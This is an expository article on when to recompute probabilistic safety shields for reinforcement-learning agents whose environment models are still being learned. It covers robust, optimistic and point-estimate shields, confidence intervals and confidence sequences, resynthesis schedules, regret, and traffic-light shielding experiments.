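# When to recompute a safety shield while its environment model is being learned

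## How a shield is computed from a model that is still being learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Over many runs, called episodes, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. Some of the actions it tries will be dangerous, and the agent learns this from a penalty only after the damage is done. A shield is a computed filter that stores the set of actions allowed in each state and blocks any other action before the agent takes it.

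Work on shielding learning agents goes back to 2018, when Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed a shield once, before any learning, from a safety requirement and an abstract model of the environment. Often nobody can supply such a model, and it has to be learned from the agent's own experience. A shield computed from a learned model becomes stale when the agent collects more observations or the environment changes. Recomputing the shield from the current model estimate is called resynthesis. When to resynthesize depends on the inputs to the computation and on how much a few more observations would change the resulting shield.

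### From a model to a set of permitted actions

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and a probability T(s,a,s') of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells. In one cell beside a building, the action "north" moves the drone north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into the wall.

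A safety requirement specifies the states to avoid and usually a horizon h, the number of steps for which they must be avoided. If a crash has even a tiny chance of happening at every step, it will happen eventually, so a requirement over unlimited time would forbid nearly everything. The mission time or the expected battery life can serve as h.

The computation works backwards from the end of the horizon. Write V(s,k) for the highest probability, over all possible policies, of staying safe for k more steps from state s. With no steps left, V(s,0) is 1 if s is a safe state and 0 if it is not. For longer horizons, each action gets the average of what follows it:

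Q(s,a,k) = Σ T(s,a,s') · V(s',k−1), summed over the possible next states s'.

V(s,k) is the largest of these values over the actions available in s, or 0 if s is unsafe. After h rounds, Q(s,a,h) is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a drone flying north has a one in twenty chance of being blown into a wall, and can stay safe with probability 0.98 once it reaches the next cell. Going north is then safe with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, so the risk is about 7%.

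The shield compares that number with a limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shields whose models the agent learns as it goes. Its shield permits an action when Q(s,a,h) ≥ 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. At the default θ = 0.05, the drone may not go north. If no action in a state passes, the shield permits the safest one available and any other whose safety probability is within a small margin κ of it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the same fallback without the margin, so only the safest actions remain. With its software library, a user can build a shield in a few lines of code that specify a model file, a query for the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold of 0.05.

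The limit strongly affects what the agent learns. In one of the drone experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield with zero tolerance made the drone take the long way round the buildings, and it earned a lower final reward. With 3% or 5% tolerance, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster than with no shield.

A shield of this kind checks each action separately, so the total risk over a run can exceed the limit. Suppose a task has four steps and a risk limit of 10%, and at every step the agent can choose between a risky action that fails 10% of the time and a harmless one. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues,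 2026) proves that no shield can both hold every policy to a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that already respects the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does bound the total risk, by having the shield keep track of a risk budget for the rest of the run. Brorholt and colleagues recompute the simpler per-action check during learning, so "safe" below means safe by that check.

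### Learning the probabilities

So far we have assumed that T is known. When the model is learned, the standard, weaker assumption is that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For example, the drone's designer knows that wind can push the drone diagonally, but not how often. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) make this assumption in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, and Brorholt and colleagues follow them.

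The visit count N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and N(s,a,s') is the number of those times that led to s'. Because the probabilities do not depend on earlier history, each visit is an independent draw from the same distribution. The obvious estimate of T(s,a,s') is therefore the observed frequency, N(s,a,s') divided by N(s,a). This estimate is unstable when there are few visits, so Brorholt and colleagues add imaginary observations, nine for each possible next state in their experiments. Suppose a drone's action has two possible outcomes, and the drone hit the wall in 3 of 10 tries. The observed frequency is 30%, and the adjusted estimate is 12/28, or 43%. With 300 hits in 1,000 tries, the two estimates are nearly equal.

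A single number of this kind, a point estimate, gives no indication of how far off it may be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies a margin. With N visits, the true probability lies within

sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ. A shield depends on many transitions at once, so Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the permitted chance of error equally among all of them. Then all the intervals hold together with the confidence originally asked for. The result is an interval MDP: a model in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds.

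The bounds tighten slowly, because halving a margin takes four times as many visits. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall error chance of 10%, each transition gets δ = 0.0001. The margin is then ±22 percentage points after 100 visits, ±7 points after 1,000, and ±2.2 points after 10,000.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives wider intervals than necessary, especially for rare events. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the counts. If the drone has never hit the wall in 100 attempts, the upper bound on the probability of a hit is 22% with Hoeffding's inequality and about 9% with Clopper–Pearson at the same δ. Neither bound can show that an unseen transition is impossible. If the designer does not know the graph, their method also needs the assumption that every existing transition has at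 least some minimum probability. Once the lower bounds of the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another next state.

### Robust, optimistic and point-estimate shields

An interval MDP gives a range of safety probabilities for each action, so someone has to decide which end to compare with the limit.

Brorholt and colleagues explain the choice with a single action. The estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state after it lies between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield judges each action by the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It uses 30% and blocks the action. An optimistic shield judges by the best, uses 10% and permits it. A point-estimate shield ignores the interval and compares the single estimated risk with the limit. If that estimate sits in the middle of the range, at exactly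 20%, the action just passes, and one more bad outcome in the data would block it. (Heck and colleagues also write of optimistic and pessimistic shields, but they mean assumptions about how the agent will behave elsewhere, with the probabilities known.)

The probabilities of all next states must add up to 1, so the worst case cannot always give every bad outcome its upper bound. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes: a crash, with probability between 0.1 and 0.3; a ledge from which the agent stays safe half the time, with probability between 0.2 and 0.4; and a safe path, with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The computation first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.7, then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. The crash gets 0.3, the ledge 0.3 and the path 0.4, for a safety probability of 0.55. Assigning the remainder to the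 best outcomes first gives the best case, 0.80. The backward computation repeats this step for every state and action in every round.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the robust value never overestimates an action's safety. Galesloot and colleagues conclude that, with the chosen confidence, every action that meets the limit under the robust reading also meets it in the real environment. Point estimates give no such guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on variants of three test environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on point estimates earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Robust shields met it wherever they could be built, but with the fewest samples, the intervals in one Pac-Man variant were too wide for any robust shield to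 exist. The experiments used only three random seeds and measured safety over 15 episodes, so the case for robust shields rests more on the proof than on these results.

The guarantee limits exploration. Before any data arrive, every interval runs from almost 0 to 1, so in the worst case almost every action appears unsafe. An untried action fails the same comparison as one known to be risky. Brorholt and colleagues found that their robust shields relied mainly on the fallback for the first 1,000 episodes, whereas the optimistic ones classified almost every action as safe from the start. The robust shields also did not always end with the safer policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found a mediocre route. Its frequent visits there narrowed the intervals, and the shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives, some of them possibly safer, still had wide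 intervals.

A shield can become stale as more data arrives. Suppose an action's true risk and its observed frequency are both 15%, and the limit is 20%. With the error chance used above, the upper bound on the risk is about 25% after 500 visits, so a robust shield blocks the action. After 2,000 visits the bound is just under 20%, and a shield computed then would permit the action. The shield computed at 500 visits keeps blocking it until someone recomputes the shield.

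### The resynthesis loop and its clocks

Brorholt and colleagues put the pieces together in a loop, which starts with all counts at zero and a first shield computed from no data:

1. The agent acts, normally by taking the best action the shield permits.
2. The program adds the observed transition to the counts, and the agent updates its policy.
3. From time to time, the program re-estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts so far.
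4. It computes a new shield from the new estimates.
5. The new shield replaces the old one, and the agent carries on.

In the first step, the agent by design bypasses the shield with probability 0.05 and picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Restricting these random picks to permitted actions made the agent stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, which kept it from more promising routes in two of the five test environments. Recomputing the shield more often does not make these random picks safer.

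The first reason not to run steps 3 to 5 after every action is that estimating the model and updating the shield take the most computation in this loop. The largest of the five environments has 2,000 states, so with a horizon of 100, one resynthesis computes 200,000 state values, each over all available actions, to account for perhaps one new observation. Pranger and Könighofer compute their risks only once, before training, because this can take so much computation.

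That one observation changes only the estimates for one action in one state. If N(s,a) was already 1,000, the margin shrinks by 0.05% and the observed frequency moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. Resynthesizing the shield after each observation would therefore nearly always return the same shield.

Changing the shield often can also cause problems. Könighofer and colleagues point out that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's restrictions stay fixed. A shield that changes at every step removes that assurance, because a new set of permitted actions is effectively a new environment for the agent. Frequent updates also complicate the confidence intervals, since Hoeffding's margin applies to a fixed number of visits. Dividing δ by a further 1,000 lets the intervals hold at 1,000 different visit counts together, but in the example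 above it widens every margin by about 30%.

When the model is known, frequent recomputation can be worthwhile. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a program that recomputes its shield after each decision by another player in the environment, if enough time remains before the agent's next choice. The probabilities are given, so the new information is which move the other player made, and the program can reuse much of the earlier computation.

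While the model is being learned, the shield is recomputed on a schedule. The period during which one shield stays in force is called an epoch, and the schedule determines when each epoch ends. The simplest schedule counts steps, which suits systems that never reset, such as traffic lights. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Könighofer et al., 2020) builds traffic-light shields that adapt to the observed traffic while the junction is running. During training the system usually does reset, so the schedule can count episodes instead, which prevents the shield from changing in the middle of a run. Brorholt and colleagues do this, and by default they resynthesize the shield every 1,000 episodes.

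Visit counts track what the agent has learned more closely than counts of steps or episodes, which increase even when the agent learns nothing. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, a learning algorithm that recomputes its policy when the visits to some state and action have doubled. The same rule can be used to decide when to recompute a shield. Doubling a count, whatever its size, narrows its Hoeffding margin by 29%.

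The remaining option is to recompute the shield when a test on the data, the estimates or the environment's behaviour detects a change. This is mainly useful in environments whose probabilities can shift. A high visit count does not make an estimate reliable there, because Hoeffding's inequality, as Suilen and colleagues note, assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution. After a shift, the counts combine old and new observations, and the formula gives a narrow interval around a mixture of the two.

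## What an out-of-date shield costs in safety and reward

How an out-of-date shield affects safety and reward depends on how the shield treats uncertainty and whether the environment has changed. In a fixed environment, a robust shield whose intervals contain the true probabilities stays sound at any age, and the agent loses only reward. A point-estimate or optimistic shield may permit a dangerous action until it is recomputed. If the environment changes, even a robust shield can become unsafe.

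### Robust shields in a fixed environment

Suppose that every interval contains the true probability when the program computes the shield. The soundness of a robust shield then follows by working backwards from the end of the horizon, as the computation itself does:

1. With no steps left, the robust value of a state equals its true safety probability: 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not.
2. Suppose that with k − 1 steps left, no state's robust value exceeds its true safety probability. With k steps left, the computation picks the distribution with the lowest average from all those the intervals allow. The true distribution is one of these, so the robust value of an action cannot exceed its true value.
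3. Repeating the second step h times shows that the robust value of every action over the whole horizon is at most its true safety probability Q(s,a,h).
4. Outside the fallback, the shield permits an action only if its robust value is at least 1 − θ. The true value is then at least 1 − θ as well.

This argument holds however old the shield is, because an interval that contained the true probability after 500 visits still contains it after 50,000, whether or not anyone has since computed a narrower one.

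The fallback is an exception, because the fourth step does not apply to the actions it permits. An old shield may rank a familiar action with a 30% risk above a little-tried one with a true risk of 6% and an upper bound of 40%. Newer data could reverse that order, so in such states an old shield can reduce safety as well as reward. Brorholt and colleagues found that in their aircraft task the shield mostly used the fallback, because learning how the other plane moves takes a lot of data. Their default intervals come from an updating rule that gives no statistical guarantee on finite data, so the argument above applies only to their variant with Hoeffding intervals.

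Everywhere else, the drawback of an old shield is that it keeps blocking safe actions. If each new interval lies inside the old one, a new robust shield allows every action that the old one allowed, and perhaps more. A new interval can extend beyond the old one on one side because the observed frequency has moved. The program can then keep only the overlap of the two, which still contains the true probability if both intervals do.

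Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that complies with their risk-budget shield meets the required safety probability over the whole run, if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also bound the reward that the shield costs. The bound uses three quantities:

- η is the largest distance between an action's true next-state distribution and any distribution its intervals allow. The distance is total variation, the most by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of an event.
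- H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps until it is settled whether the run is safe.
- κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement even in the worst case.

If total rewards lie between −B and B and the program computes the robust values exactly, the best policy under the shield falls short of the best safe policy by at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH).

The proof also needs other conditions, such as that the intervals preserve the graph of possible transitions. With κ = 0.05 and H = 20, the bound is 80% of the reward range 2B at η = 0.01, 29% at η = 0.001 and 4% at η = 0.0001. Each of these tenfold reductions in η takes about 100 times as much data, and a stale shield keeps the η it was computed with. The bounds are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

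### Point-estimate and optimistic shields

A point-estimate shield has no margin to protect against an unlucky sample. Suppose an action's true risk is 25%, the limit is 20%, and the shield uses the observed frequency of bad outcomes. It wrongly permits the action if at most 20% of the tries so far went badly. The chance of this is 53% after 10 tries, 15% after 100, and about one in 9,000 after 1,000. If the program computes the shield after 10 tries and never recomputes it, the agent may keep taking the action even after collecting enough data for a new shield to block it.

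An optimistic shield permits dangerous actions for longer, because it blocks an action only once the lower bound on the action's risk exceeds the limit. For a true risk of 30%, a limit of 20% and the error chance of 0.0001 used earlier, this takes about 500 visits and 150 failures, even if the program recomputes the shield after every visit. Any delay in recomputing it adds to both numbers.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments comparing point-estimate and robust shields also indicate how an out-of-date shield affects safety and reward. The researchers sampled every action in every state equally often from a simulator, computed a shield from the samples, and then trained an agent under it without updating the shield. They varied the number of samples per action from 10 to 20,000, so their results compare shields frozen at different stages of learning. For each sample size, they tested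 two robust shields, one computed with the graph of possible transitions already given and one with the graph learned from the samples. Both used intervals with a joint confidence of 95%. The reference was a shield computed from the true probabilities.

The six environments were two versions each of three tasks:

- **Media streaming:** the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. In one version it may use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps, and in the other it must keep a randomly moving danger level at or below 20. The required safety probability is 50%.
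- **Bomb grid:** the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid on which 10% of its moves slip. In one version it must avoid bombs with probability 50%. In the other it must reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb and stay for another step, with probability 99%.
- **Pac-Man:** the agent collects coins on a 7 × 10 map and avoids a ghost. The required probability is 95%, or 50% in a version where 10% of the agent's moves go wrong.

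Freezing a point-estimate shield early, after a small or moderate number of samples, therefore led to frequent violations. With robust shields, freezing early reduced reward instead, and the rewards approached those of the reference shield as the number of samples increased.

With only 45 test episodes in total, the measured safety of a policy that is safe 95% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the tests can reveal large violations but not small ones. Sampling actions equally also favours every shield in the comparison, because an agent learning on its own tries some actions thousands of times and others hardly at all.

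### When the environment changes

The argument for robust shields assumes that the true probabilities stay inside the intervals. More generally, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states that a shield guarantees safety only if the environment conforms to the shield's assumptions.

Suppose a drone has flown north from one cell 10,000 times and hit the wall 5% of the time. With the same error chance as before, the upper bound on the risk is 7.2%, so a robust shield with a limit of 10% permits the action. If the wind then changes and the true risk rises to 30%, the old shield still permits the action.

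Recomputing the shield from all the data is slow to fix the problem. After 1,000 more flights, the pooled frequency is 7.3% and the upper bound is 9.4%, so the new shield still permits the action. Even if it were recomputed after every flight, the robust shield would block the action only after about 1,300 flights in the new wind, and about 400 of those would hit the wall. A point-estimate shield would need 2,500 flights and an optimistic one about 3,800. Faster protection requires detecting the change and discarding or discounting the old observations.

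Suilen and colleagues note that their interval-updating method still works in a changing environment but no longer converges to a fixed model. The shield can therefore be out of date even while the intervals are still being updated.

A change can also make an old shield too strict. If the wind drops, the shield keeps blocking a route that is now safe. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield with outdated assumptions may block useful behaviour or prevent the agent from ever completing its task. In its experiments with a mine-pump controller and the Atari game Seaquest, agents whose shields adapted to changing dynamics kept near-optimal rewards and still complied with their logical specifications.

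### How much lost reward a schedule can recover

Regret is the reward lost over a period compared with the best available policy. It makes sense to compare a shielded agent with the best policy that a shield computed from the true probabilities would permit. In one task by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip at every step. Unshielded agents earned 9.57 per episode, and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, agents earned 5.12 and had no unsafe episodes. Counting the 4.45 difference as regret would penalize the shielded agents for avoiding accidents.

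With this comparison, the regret in each episode has two parts:

regret = (best reward under the true shield − best reward under the current shield) + (best reward under the current shield − reward the agent earned).

The agent loses some reward because of what the shield blocks, and some because it hasn't yet learned the best policy the shield allows. Suppose the best policy under the true shield earns 10 per episode, the best under the current shield earns 6, and the agent earns 5. The shield then accounts for a loss of 4 and the agent's incomplete learning for a loss of 1. If a shield computed from all of today's data would allow a reward of 8, then 2 of the 4 are lost because the current shield is out of date, and the other 2 because the necessary data hasn't been collected yet. A schedule for recomputing the shield can directly recover only the 2 lost to its age.

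Recomputing the shield can temporarily increase the reward lost during learning, because the agent has to adapt to a new set of permitted actions. In three of the five environments that Brorholt and colleagues tested, rewards dropped after the first shield update and then recovered.

The first bracket can also be negative, because a point-estimate or optimistic shield may permit a high-reward but dangerous action that the true shield would block. Low regret therefore does not show that a shield is good, and safety violations need to be counted separately.

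Research on cautious learning without shields divides regret similarly. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts UCRL2 to sometimes fall back on a known baseline policy. Its regret bound includes UCRL2's own learning loss plus the baseline's shortfall in reward per step times the number of steps spent on it. A smaller third term depends on how much the baseline's long-run prospects vary between states.

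*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much loss remains even when nothing is out of date for longer than an episode. Its algorithm limits the expected safety cost of an episode to τ and starts with a known policy whose cost c is below τ. It uses only that policy until pessimistic cost estimates from the data leave room under τ for other policies. It then recomputes its policy after every episode, using pessimistic estimates of safety costs and optimistic estimates of rewards.

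With high probability, the algorithm never exceeds the cost limit, but its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound's main term is proportional to 1/(τ − c), where τ is the cost limit and c is the starting policy's cost. If the limit is 0.10, a starting policy with cost 0.09 makes this term five times as large as one with cost 0.05. Recomputing the shield more often cannot remove this factor.

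The initial phase, when the agent follows the safe policy, need not account for most of the reward lost in the long run. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) bounds the reward lost in this phase by an amount that depends on the size of the problem and the safety margin, and only weakly on the total number of episodes. Learning the unknown transition probabilities adds a separate term to the bound on total lost reward.

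### Why blocked actions stay blocked

If the agent always obeys the shield, it collects no new data on a blocked action. The action's visit count and interval then stay the same however often the shield is recomputed. The action described earlier, which a robust shield blocks after 500 visits because its upper bound is 25%, would still have a bound of 25% after a thousand recomputations.

Resynthesis may still unblock an action if the agent reaches the action's successor states by another route and learns that they are safer than the old intervals indicated. The action's safety value, which also depends on the safety of those states, then rises. The agent remains uncertain about where the action itself leads.

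Because of this feedback, a point-estimate shield's mistakes are easier to correct when it wrongly permits an action than when it wrongly blocks one. The agent tries the wrongly permitted action, which reduces safety, but the resulting data eventually reveal the mistake. The agent can't try a blocked action, so it collects no further data that could correct the shield.

More frequent resynthesis can make such lasting errors more likely. Suppose an action's true risk is 10% and the limit is 20%. The program first computes a point-estimate shield after 10 visits, again from plain frequencies. There is a 7% chance that at least 3 of those visits went badly, in which case the shield permanently blocks a safe action. If the program instead recomputes the shield after every visit from the tenth to the fourteenth, the chance of a block at some point rises to 16%, because each new shield gives an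 unlucky sample another opportunity to block the action.

Brorholt and colleagues recorded which states their agents visited during 10,000 episodes of a task in which an ant must get around a predator. The ant almost never left the area around its starting point under a point-estimate shield. It found the goal under robust shields, but only along narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the agent shielded using the true probabilities explored more freely around their routes. The adaptive shields limited exploration this much even though 5% of the agent's moves ignored the shield.

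Deliberate exploration outside the shield is one remedy. Another is to limit the risk of the whole policy and allow the agent to randomize. Suppose a known course of action has a 5% risk, the limit for the run is 10%, and nothing is known about an alternative, so its worst-case risk is 100%. A policy that takes the alternative with probability 1/19 has a worst-case risk of

18/19 × 5% + 1/19 × 100% = 10%.

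The agent can therefore try the alternative in about one episode in 19 without breaking the limit. If 15 of the first 100 tries fail, the upper bound on the alternative's risk falls to about 37%, and a recomputed shield lets the agent choose it in 16% of episodes. Recomputing does help to free the action here, because each new shield lets the agent collect data on it faster.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows this kind of mixing because it restricts the probabilities with which the agent chooses actions. A shield that checks each action separately blocks the alternative, however rarely the agent would take it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected all their data before training, so their experiments did not test the feedback.

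### Intervals at times chosen from the data

A robust shield is only as reliable as its confidence intervals, and the recomputation schedule affects their reliability too. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds for one sample size, which the analyst must fix before seeing any data, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) likewise explains that the guarantee does not cover computing intervals continuously and stopping when the data suggest it.

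It is dangerous for a program to check the intervals after every visit and recompute the shield as soon as some upper bound drops below the limit, because the new shield is then based on data that happened to look unusually good at that moment. At any one preset visit count, the interval has at most a δ chance of missing the true probability, but the chance that it misses at least once over many counts is larger. If the checks never end, an ordinary interval with a fixed δ will miss the true probability at some point, because random fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed multiple of its width.

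**Dividing δ.** The simplest remedy is to plan K computations and give each interval an error chance of δ/K. The probability that any of them fails is then at most δ. Hoeffding's margin becomes

sqrt(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)).

In the earlier example with δ = 0.0001 for each transition, a single computation after 1,000 visits has a margin of ±7.0 percentage points. The margin grows to ±7.8 points for K = 10, which is 11% wider, and to ±9.2 points for K = 1,000, which is 30% wider. Keeping the original margin would take 23% more visits for K = 10 and 70% more for K = 1,000. The increase is modest because K appears inside a logarithm and δ is small. For a single transition with δ = 0.05, these values of K would widen the margin by 27% and 69%.

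This calculation requires K preset visit counts. Recomputing every 1,000 episodes fixes the number of episodes but not the number of visits to each action, which depends on the agent's choices and therefore on how earlier visits turned out. One solution is to update each action's interval only when its own count reaches a preset value, such as 100, 200 or 400, and to use the latest intervals whenever the shield is resynthesized. Up to half of an action's visits may then go unused.

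The program may recompute at any step, for any reason, because the error bounds of Jaksch and colleagues cover every step. For step t, they bound the estimation error at each possible visit count below t, with a failure probability proportional to 1/t⁷. Adding these probabilities over all counts, states and actions gives a probability below δ/(15t⁶) that the true model lies outside the intervals at step t. Summed over all steps, this is less than 0.07δ.

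The price is wide intervals. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a reward, the margin in UCRL2 is

sqrt(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2N)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the overall error chance. With 250 states, four actions and δ = 10%, the margin at step 1,000,000 is ±29 percentage points for an action with 1,000 visits. UCRL2 bounds next-state probabilities by their total distance from the observed frequencies, and in this example that bound is about 8, although no two distributions can be more than 2 apart. It therefore rules out nothing.

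*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Bourel, Maillard and Talebi, 2020) attributes part of UCRL2's slow start to these loose bounds. Its algorithm, UCRL3, uses tighter bounds that also hold at all times, and a better estimate of which next states are possible. In the paper's experiments, UCRL3 shortened the initial phase before learning takes hold by about a factor of ten.

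**Confidence sequences.** A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to having a valid interval at any time chosen from the data. They need no preset number of looks and no final sample size. For outcomes that either happen or do not, one of their formulas gives a margin of

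0.85 · sqrt((ln ln(2N) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / N).

The double logarithm grows so slowly that, with δ = 0.0001, the sequence stays between 20% and 25% wider than a single Hoeffding interval from 100 to 10,000 visits. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity matters, since other constructions are usually tighter. Bourel and colleagues use one of these other constructions, which averages over many possible bounds.

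The table compares the margins for the same example. The last column gives the number of visits needed before a robust shield would permit an action with an observed risk of 12% when the limit is 20%.

| Interval | Valid at | Margin after 1,000 visits | Visits before the shield permits the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, used once | 1 preset count | ±7.0 points | 770 |
| Hoeffding with δ/10 | 10 preset counts | ±7.8 points | 950 |
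| Hoeffding with δ/1,000 | 1,000 preset counts | ±9.2 points | 1,310 |
| Averaged bound used by Bourel and colleagues | every count | ±8.0 points | 990 |
| Simple formula of Howard and colleagues | every count | ±8.6 points | 1,170 |
| UCRL2 reward interval, at step 1,000,000 | every step | ±29 points | 13,000 |

Dividing δ is simple and gives the narrowest intervals when only a few computations are planned. A confidence sequence is better if the schedule reacts to the data, and at 1,000 visits the averaged bound is already about as narrow as the interval from dividing δ by 20. The sequence should be valid for finite samples, because the shield's guarantee must hold while counts are still low. The asymptotic confidence sequences in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* don't meet this requirement, since they rely on approximations that improve with sample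 size.

None of these intervals protects against a changing environment. Howard and colleagues allow the true mean to vary over time, but their sequence then tracks the average of that mean over all observations so far. For the drone in the changed wind, an interval can be valid for that average and still lead the shield to permit an action that now fails 30% of the time.

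## Recomputing at fixed intervals

The simplest schedule is to recompute the shield after a fixed amount of experience, regardless of what the agent has observed. The interval can be every u episodes if the system resets, or every t steps if it runs continuously. After every u episodes, Brorholt and colleagues' program re-estimates the model from all the transitions recorded so far, computes a new shield and starts using it before the next episode begins.

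The program computes a shield whenever the episode number is a multiple of u. This includes episode 0, so it computes the first shield from no data, and the agent acts under that shield for u episodes. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the program computes 40 shields with u = 250 and five with u = 2,000. Training waits for each computation to finish, so every shield uses all the data collected before it takes effect.

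If the interval is longer than training, there is only one shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can work this way because they sample from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Brorholt and colleagues also want few accidents while the agent collects data, so they need a shield before they have a good model.

### Traffic lights

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* schedules shield updates by the number of one-second steps, because traffic lights never reset. The program collects data for 1,000 steps, then computes a new shield every 500 steps and uses it immediately.

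The shield receives each command from a junction's controller and either passes it on or replaces it. It minimizes the long-run average of two equally weighted penalties. One is the difference between the longest queue on the north–south road and the longest on the east–west road. The other is a fixed penalty for overruling the controller. The shield does not limit the probability of an accident, so the results concern traffic flow and apply to safety only by analogy.

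The model records the lengths of four queues and the controller's current command. A queue can be any length, so the model caps each recorded length, initially at three cars, and treats all longer queues alike. At each recomputation, the program updates the transition probabilities and raises the cap for any queue that has exceeded it.

Traffic changes over the day, so the program discounts old observations. For each state and action, it keeps a weight α for every possible next state. After each observation, it multiplies these weights by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. The estimated probability of a next state is its share of the total weight. In the paper's example, an action has 162 possible next states, each starting with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.9. After one observation, the state that occurred has a weight of 1.9 and the others 0.9, so its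 estimated probability rises from 0.6% to 1.3%.

In the earlier drone example, where a change of wind raised the risk of flying north from 5% to 30%, discounting would greatly speed up the response. With all observations weighted equally, a point estimate takes 2,500 new flights to reach the 10% limit. With λ = 0.99, the expected estimate passes the limit after 23. The schedule adds further delay. If the program recomputes the shield every 500 flights, the old shield stays in force for between 23 and 523 flights after the change. The average is about 270 flights, of which about 80 would hit the wall.

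Discounting works poorly with robust shields because it limits how much evidence the program can accumulate. With λ = 0.99 and the error chance used earlier, the Hoeffding margin never falls below about ±16 percentage points, so a robust shield with a 10% limit would block flying north even in the old, gentler wind.

The first traffic test used a single junction whose controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green. After 500 steps, the share of cars arriving on the east–west road rose to 65%, and without a shield, queues built up. Shields with penalties of 5, 7 and 9 for overriding the controller all cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude and eventually performed equally well, but those with higher penalties took longer to start intervening.

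The researchers explain that the program had to raise the caps several times before the model described the queues accurately enough. With caps of three, the model can represent an imbalance of at most three cars, so correcting it seldom seems worth a charge of 9. No cap rose by more than one at any update, and the cap for the busiest queue took until step 4,500 to rise from 3 to 11. If each recomputation raises a cap by only one, halving the interval would roughly halve that delay.

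The exact amount of discounting mattered much less. The main experiments used λ = 0.3, which eventually gives the latest observation of an action 70% of the total weight. Other values changed waiting times only slightly, and larger values brought the improvement slightly sooner.

In the second test, the researchers shielded six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki and blocked part of a highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000. Drivers detoured onto smaller roads, and the shields again cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. In a third test, the shields gave priority to buses, which waited less while other traffic waited longer.

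These experiments compare regularly updated shields with no shield. They don't test a shield that is computed once and never updated, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from recomputing. The slow start with high charges suggests that some of it did. The researchers used only one interval. They had little reason to recompute less often, since a shield of this size took about a second at most to compute, but they suggest skipping a recomputation when a statistical test finds no change.

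### When the program must also learn the states

The traffic and Brorholt studies assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Without that knowledge, the program also has to build the model's states from the agent's history. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) does this with automata learning, a family of methods that infer a state machine from recorded sequences of actions and observations.

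The agent starts exploring with no model of its environment. The program learns an MDP of the features that matter for safety from the recorded sequences, then uses this MDP to compute a shield. The agent continues exploring, and the program repeats the process with the new data. As the agents explored more, the learned models improved, and the resulting shields could prevent many safety violations.

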